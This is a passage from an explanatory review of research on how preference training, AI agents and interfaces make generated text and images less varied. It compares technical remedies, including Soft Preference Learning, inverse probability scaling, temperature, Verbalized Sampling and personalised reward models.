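Castro and colleagues' model can't show this trade-off because it gives each user only one preference. Real people want a comedy one evening and a documentary the next. An agent that always picks what best fits a person's profile can narrow that person's choices, just as a default narrows a population's. In the second study, the narrowing was worse when the agent picked items one at a time than when it picked the whole set at once.

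The measure of distinctiveness is also limited because it records how popular the chosen items are, not whether different people get different items. If an agent recommended the same obscure film to everyone, each person would get a high score even though their choices were identical. This matters less in the first study, where the agent could pick only from pages the user already followed. Neither study covers the common case in which an agent suggests a few options and the person decides. The first study also discarded about 16% of the choices because an agent failed to name one of the two pages, and most of these failures came from the generic agent.

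### Do people avoid text that sounds machine-made?

People sometimes resist the similarity once they notice it. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, tracked words in the abstracts of research papers. Use of "delve" fell sharply soon after people pointed out in early 2024 that ChatGPT overused it. But "significant", which ChatGPT also uses often, kept becoming more common. It was already an ordinary word in research papers, so it is much less likely to make a reader suspect that ChatGPT was used.

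*Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found a similar split in the full text of articles. "Delve" became more common in 2024 and less common in 2025, while "underscore" was still spreading. Word counts can't show whether authors are removing the best-known signs of AI, developers have changed their models, or authors have switched to models that use different words.

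Writers have a reason to hide signs of AI use. When evaluators in Doshi and Hauser's experiment learned that a writer had received AI ideas, they reduced the writer's claim to ownership of the story by at least 25%. Most still considered the use of AI ethical.

In terms of Castro and colleagues' model, suspicious readers make the default less attractive, which encourages writers to put in more effort. But this pressure works only on features that people recognise. A writer can delete "delve" and keep the same argument, structure and examples as everyone else who asked the same question. Sourati and colleagues found that variation in the complexity of paper abstracts declined over a period that ran to November 2024, months after "delve" had started to disappear.

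## Which choices in training, data and interface preserve diversity?

A developer can preserve diversity by changing the training objective, the training data, how the trained model generates answers, or the interface where people make choices. Changes to training affect everyone who uses the model, but they require access to its weights. Anyone can change a prompt, although this leaves the model itself unchanged.

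### Separate settings for variety and closeness

The KL penalty rewards both variety and closeness to the reference model, and one setting, β, controls both. Soft Preference Learning, a training method by Slocum and colleagues, gives each its own setting. The model maximises

average reward + α × entropy of π + β × average of ln π_ref(y)

A higher α favours variety, and a higher β favours text that the reference model finds likely. If a share p of annotators prefers y to the only alternative, the optimum is

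π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

Ordinary RLHF and DPO set α equal to β. If both are 0.1 and the reference model is neutral, an 80/20 split among annotators becomes odds of about a million to one in the model's answers. Raising α to 0.2 reduces the odds to 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, so the minority's answer appears about 0.1% of the time. With α at 1, the odds are 4 to 1 and the minority's answer appears 20% of the time.

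The method also reduces the influence of a biased reference model. In the earlier tea and coffee example, keeping β at 0.1 and raising α to 1 increases tea's share of answers from 37% to 49%, closer to the annotators' 60%.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on HH-RLHF with β at 0.1 and α between 0.1 and 1.1. They paired three quality measures with three diversity measures. On all nine pairs, the method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised sampling temperature. On six, it also beat the other sampling methods they tried.

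More variety helped most on hard problems. With 128 attempts at the hardest school mathematics questions, a version of Mistral-7B trained with Soft Preference Learning outperformed one trained with ordinary DPO by 10%, and it matched the DPO model's result after 84 attempts. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium questions, because a model that usually gets the answer right gains little from trying other methods.

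The researchers recommend an α between β and 1, because quality falls as α rises. Noise in the annotators' choices is one reason, and the formula suggests another, which is that a higher α weakens the reference model's influence. Suppose the reference model gives a garbled text a probability ten billion times lower than a good one. That factor carries over in full when α equals β, but shrinks to ten when α is 1 and β is 0.1, which is too small because there are vastly more garbled texts than good ones. Keeping out nonsense then depends almost entirely on the rewards, and few preference datasets contain enough nonsense to teach a reward model to reject it.

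### Matching the annotators' split

Xiao and colleagues propose preference matching, which drops the reference model from the objective. They proved that the extra term must be −ln π(y), apart from less important terms, for the model's output shares to equal the choice shares that the reward model predicts. The average of −ln π(y) is the entropy, so preference matching corresponds to Soft Preference Learning with α at 1 and β at 0. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family would not remove the bias.

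Without a reference model, nothing in the objective prevents garbled text. Xiao and colleagues therefore tested a version that applies the new term only to responses resembling natural language. They measured the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences, which would be zero for a perfect match. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, though neither came close to a match. The method also fits the model to the reward model's preferences rather than the public's, so if the reward model overstated the size of majorities, the trained model would too.

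### Rewarding rare answers more

During training, the model produces a group of answers, and inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each answer's reward by that answer's share of the group. If two answers are equally good but one makes up half the group and the other a tenth, the rarer one gets five times the reward. This cancels the advantage that common answers have in ordinary training.

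In the idealised equations, each answer's long-run share is proportional to its reward, whatever the starting mix. Rewards of 4 and 1 lead to an 80/20 split. But this rule doesn't suit Bradley-Terry rewards, because only the differences between them matter. Rewards of 14 and 11 describe the same preference as 4 and 1, yet they lead to a 56/44 split. A developer who wanted output in proportion to preferences would have to use e^r as the reward, where r is the Bradley-Terry reward.

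Sinha and colleagues tested the method on puzzles with a known list of valid solutions. The table shows the share of those solutions that the trained models found.

| Task | Ordinary GRPO | With inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Working out causes from experiments | 16% | 44% |
| Rebuilding 3D shapes from a view from above | 32% | 90% |
| Finding logical rules for gene interactions | 10% | 61% |

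In a drug-design test, the method also found 7,371 different high-scoring molecules, compared with 5,695 for an established method. Its main drawback is that it must count how often each answer occurs. With groups of only four answers, it found 18% of the solutions to the first puzzle, barely more than ordinary training. Essays, unlike molecules and puzzle solutions, almost never repeat exactly, so a developer would first have to decide which essays count as the same answer.

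Other recent methods train a model to vary its answers on demand. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses special tokens, each of which produces a different kind of answer. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the conversation dataset of the same name, gives the model a controllable source of variation before reinforcement learning begins. The paper reports that this preserved diversity during training on mathematics and code.

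### Does training on human answers help?

If a model's answers have become less varied than people's, an obvious remedy is to train it on what people wrote. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* proves a limit on how much the model's diversity can then differ from people's, measured by the chance that two answers match. The model's chance differs from people's by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01 and two people's answers match 30% of the time, two of the model's answers must match between 20% and 40% of the time.

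The guarantee is useful only if the model fits the human answers closely, which can be difficult. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) compared language models' outputs with 1,477 problems from a school mathematics curriculum and 3,021 comments that 61 teachers wrote on students' essays. They trained two small models on about half of the topics and tested them on the rest. Imitating the human examples reduced the average embedding similarity between outputs by 21%, but the outputs were still 30% more alike than the human ones.

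Quality also suffered. Only 75% of the trained models' essay comments met the researchers' standards for accuracy or relevance, and many used stock questions such as "Why is this relevant?" DPO with the human text as the preferred answer did little better. On essay comments, the models quickly learned to tell human from machine text by style, which left little else for them to learn from the training.

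These results are consistent with the theorem. The fine-tuning study gave its models many examples of the distribution they had to copy, in the form of survey answers and programs, while Tan and colleagues asked small models to apply a teacher's judgment to new topics.

### Why doesn't a higher temperature solve it?

Temperature is the usual setting for making a trained model less predictable. At temperature t, the software raises each possible next token's probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to one. A t above 1 makes rare tokens more likely, including bad ones.

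Suppose one good token has a probability of 90%, ten other good tokens share 9.9%, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the last 0.1%. The table shows how these probabilities change as the temperature rises. The last column assumes the same probabilities at every step.

| Temperature | Favourite | Good alternatives | Unsuitable tokens | Chance of 50 tokens without an unsuitable one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
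| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 19% | 1.3% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 29% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 19% | 19% | 62% | almost 0% |

At a temperature of 1.5, the favourite is still twice as likely as all the good alternatives together, but almost every passage of 50 tokens contains a mistake. Soft Preference Learning avoids many of these mistakes because α flattens the probabilities of whole texts, so a text with one absurd word remains less likely than a good text. Token-by-token temperature can select the absurd word because it doesn't take the probability of the whole text into account.

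Developers often try to remove bad tokens by cutting off the end of the model's ranked list of next tokens. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking is too unreliable for this to work well. They had models continue a text from many different next tokens and used another language model to judge whether the results made sense. Good and bad tokens were mixed together far down the list, so a strict cut-off removed good options and a loose one let in nonsense. Larger models did only slightly better.

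If a cut-off keeps 90% of the good continuations at each of 50 steps, only 0.5% of the good texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that every method that relies on a cut-off loses good texts exponentially in this way, provided that enough steps have a real conflict between keeping good tokens and excluding bad ones. They measured this conflict directly over at most three steps, because the number of possible continuations grows so quickly.

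### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling changes the prompt instead of the probabilities. A user or an app asks the model for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with an estimate of each one's probability, and can then pick one at random. They can also ask only for unlikely answers, such as those with a probability below 10%.

Zhang and colleagues, who designed the method, argue that a narrow model gives the most typical response to any prompt. For a request for one joke, that is a familiar joke, but for a request for a distribution, it is a varied list that resembles what the model learned before preference training. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution of US states, its probabilities closely matched how often the states appeared in a large collection of training text. When asked directly for a state, models kept naming a few, such as California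 and Texas.

In creative writing, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests, and larger models gained more. The method recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. Quality fell if the prompt asked for too many answers at once.

Later tests are less favourable to asking for probabilities along with the answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that a plain request for all possible answers works about as well. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the possible answers. Adding a request for probabilities lowered that to 87%, although it raised a small Llama model's coverage slightly, from 92% to 94%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the model seeing its earlier answers and avoiding repeats, rather than from the probabilities.

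Tan and colleagues tested Verbalized Sampling on newer models, along with the request for dissimilar answers described earlier. Together, the two prompts reduced embedding similarity by 28% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. With Verbalized Sampling, Gemini's mathematics problems became about as varied as those written by humans, by this measure.

The kind of work the problems required changed much less. Across the models, the share of problems that required only a calculation fell from 81% to 64%, compared with 49% in the human curriculum. Some of the added variety was just new numbers. Problems that required students to analyse someone's reasoning or connect two representations remained very rare, so a teacher would get twenty worksheets that looked different but mostly gave students practice in the same skill.

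Developers with access to a model's weights can supplement prompting by replacing some of the model's layers with the corresponding layers from before post-training. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), this raised diversity while keeping answers accurate, and it still helped when combined with Verbalized Sampling. Restoring the layers makes more answers likely, while the prompt brings out more of the answers the model can already give.

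### Trading reward against diversity in images

Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start with random noise and remove it in steps. The early steps set the broad composition, and the later ones add detail. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues, 2024) uses this order to combine two models. The original model guides the early steps, so different starting noise leads to different compositions. A version trained on human preferences gradually takes over and makes the image more attractive.

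Combining the two models lets the user adjust the balance between reward and diversity for each picture, whereas a KL penalty requires a new training run for every setting. Each run used 32 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and the researchers tried eight settings. The penalty setting that worked best for one generator made another break down. Combining the models also gave a better balance than the penalty did. Participants in a 36-person study preferred the combined models' pictures for both quality and diversity, but the study compared them only with pictures from a model trained without any penalty. The developer has to keep both models.

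Later researchers turned to reinforcement learning and tried to fix the problem in training itself. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) attributes repetitive outputs to reward models that score each picture separately. Ten almost identical pictures can then all earn the top score, so the training signal has to compare pictures with one another to discourage repetition.

*When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) found that the usual entropy bonus doesn't help these image models. The entropy of the generation steps stayed constant during training even as the pictures became more alike. The paper instead measures entropy with a program that represents what a picture looks like. Adding this measure to training improved the balance between quality and diversity in the recent generators FLUX.dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. An entropy bonus therefore protects only the differences its measure can detect. This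 is also a reason to be cautious about applying the language-model methods above to images.

### A separate preference for each user

Pooling forces a choice between groups only if everyone gets the same reward model. A personalised reward model can score the same picture differently for each user. Learning every user's taste from scratch would take too many comparisons, so many methods share information between people. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes one such method, PAL, which represents each person as a weighted mix of a few typical users. Someone might be 70% typical watercolour fan and 30% typical ink fan. The system then only has to learn that person's weights.

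*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) lists ways to use the resulting rewards. A developer can train a separate generator for each user, add a small personal component to a shared one, steer a shared generator as it writes, or have it produce several candidates and show the one with the highest personal reward. Choosing among candidates is the simplest, but it fails if the shared generator has already collapsed. If pooled training has cut ink drawings to one in a million outputs, 64 candidates will include one only about once in 16,000 requests.

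#### What the system must know about a user

In *ViPer*, Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) asked people to write comments on as few as eight pictures instead of collecting clicks. A language model turned the comments into lists of liked and disliked features, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colours", which guided the image generator. A slider controlled how strongly the lists affected the images.

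In a test with 20 people, each participant saw eight pictures for the same prompt, one of them personalised to their own taste. They ranked that picture first 86% of the time when the other seven were not personalised, and 65% of the time when the others were personalised to different participants. Chance would give 12.5%. The second result is better evidence that the pictures matched individual tastes, because a personalised picture could stand out among seven ordinary ones just by looking different. It also shows that even 20 people's tastes differed enough for a single shared style to disappoint many of them.

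Some systems can personalise text without any ratings. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) ranked candidate texts using only a profile of what each user had written about. Its method matched one of the strongest methods that learn from labelled examples and came close to the best. But it measured success by word overlap with users' own texts, which is weak evidence of whether they would have liked the result. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well leading reward models recognise individual preferences and found that they still struggle.

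#### Privacy and narrowing

A record of someone's taste can help to identify them. In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built numerical profiles from the pictures that users liked and disliked. A simple program could then pick the right user out of 300 about 6% of the time, which is about 20 times the rate expected by chance. The profiles can't reliably identify someone on their own, but a company would usually have other data to combine with them. Mo and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the profiles capture stable tastes, but that stability also makes the profiles sensitive data.

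Personalisation can also reduce variety for each person instead of across the population. Matz and colleagues found that personalised agents chose items that were less popular than those chosen by generic agents, but chose a narrower range for each person. Retraining a personal copy of the generator on each user's picks would make this worse. Each copy would have a single chooser, so Ferbach and colleagues' theorem would apply, and without reference data the copy would end up producing only its user's favourites. Pictures would still differ between users, but each user would see less and less that was new.

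### What the screen can change

People who see a single answer can't tell how narrow a model's range of answers is. *Beyond One Output* (2026) reports on interviews with people who work with language models about how they judge prompts. One participant had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts hundreds of times by hand to find rare behaviour. Showing many answers side by side would make rare behaviour easier to find, and might lead more users to ask for something different.

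#### More candidates

Showing users more candidates makes them more likely to find an unusual style. When the model is retrained on users' choices, having more candidates makes a shared favourite take over faster, but it protects minority styles if users have different tastes and each judges a whole grid of candidates.

Both results come from equations. Among the studies discussed here, the closest test with people is Doshi and Hauser's story experiment, in which access to five AI ideas made people's stories about as similar to each other as access to one idea did. That experiment involved no retraining, and all the ideas came from the same model. Comparing extra candidates also takes time, and tired users may start to choose carelessly.

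#### Cheaper ways to state a preference

Sliders, example pictures or short comments could make it easier for people to describe what they want, and Castro and colleagues' model implies that this would make finished work more varied. But the improvement is gradual. In the summaries example, halving the effort of giving instructions reduces the share of users who accept the default from 61% to 55%, and halving it again reduces it to 46%. Many people want something so close to the default that even a small effort to change it isn't worthwhile.

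Salehi and colleagues' test of written comments shows that an easier way to express taste can produce pictures that people prefer, but it did not measure whether a whole community's pictures became more varied.

#### Hidden popularity counts

Hiding a picture's vote count should stop an early lead from attracting more attention. The Music Lab experiment supports this for songs. Their success was more equal and depended less on chance when people couldn't see download counts.

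The result should apply best to public galleries of AI art. But hiding vote counts there removes a signal that can help people find good work among thousands of items. A gallery could keep that benefit by hiding each picture's count only until the picture has had a fair number of views.

### The remedies compared

In the table, "proved" means that a result follows mathematically from the assumptions given earlier, and "measured" means that an experiment tested it, sometimes only with simulated users. "Conjectured" means that the result is a reasonable expectation, but the work discussed here neither proves nor tests it. For methods without retraining, the start is the reference or pretrained model.

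| Remedy | Diversity | Fairness between groups | Dependence on the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Preference Learning | Measured: better balance with quality | Proved: proportional at α = 1 with a neutral reference model | Proved: higher α weakens the reference model's influence |
| Preference matching | Proved: keeps the spread in the rewards | Measured: closer to the reward model's split, but no match | Proved: the reference model has no influence in the ideal case |
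| Inverse probability scaling | Measured: finds more valid solutions | Conjectured: depends on whose rewards it uses | Proved: no dependence in the idealised equations |
| Training for variety on demand | Measured: preserved in mathematics and code | Conjectured: helps if the options include minority tastes | Conjectured: limited to what the model can already produce |
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Measured: strong for surveys, weak for teaching | Conjectured: reflects whoever wrote the answers | Measured: approaches human diversity from above and below |
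| Higher temperature | Measured: rises, but text breaks down | Conjectured: little reliable help | Conjectured: early favourites keep their lead |
| Verbalized Sampling | Measured: rises, partly on the surface | Conjectured: minority answers appear more often | Conjectured: reflects the pretraining data |
| Restoring pretrained layers | Measured: rises with little loss of accuracy | Conjectured: depends on the pretraining data | Conjectured: relies more on the pretrained model |
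| Combining original and tuned image models | Measured: better balance with reward | Conjectured: restores styles that tuning removed | Conjectured: relies more on the original model |
| Perceptual entropy for images | Measured: better balance with quality | Conjectured: protects only visible differences | Conjectured: slows the growth of early leads |
| Personalised reward models | Proved: each user's own retraining loop still narrows | Measured: most people prefer pictures made for them | Conjectured: early choices may fix a user's profile |
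| More candidates | Proved: falls faster if everyone shares one taste | Proved: smaller groups survive if tastes alternate | Proved: the order of selection matters less |
| Cheaper ways to state a preference | Proved: finished work varies more in Castro and colleagues' model | Conjectured: helps people with unusual tastes most | Conjectured: people rely less on the default |
| Hidden popularity counts | Measured: more equal success for songs | Conjectured: gives niche styles more attention | Measured: success depends less on chance |
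| Pluralistic curation | Measured: more kinds of image survive | Proved: protects groups above a threshold size | Proved: none in the two-output example with large pools |
| Reference data in each round | Measured: prevents collapse in image tests | Proved: guarantees a minimum share for whatever it contains | Proved: none if there is enough of it |
| Dissimilar candidates | Measured: more values among the options | Measured: simulated minority tastes become learnable | Conjectured: reduces the pull of the usual answer |
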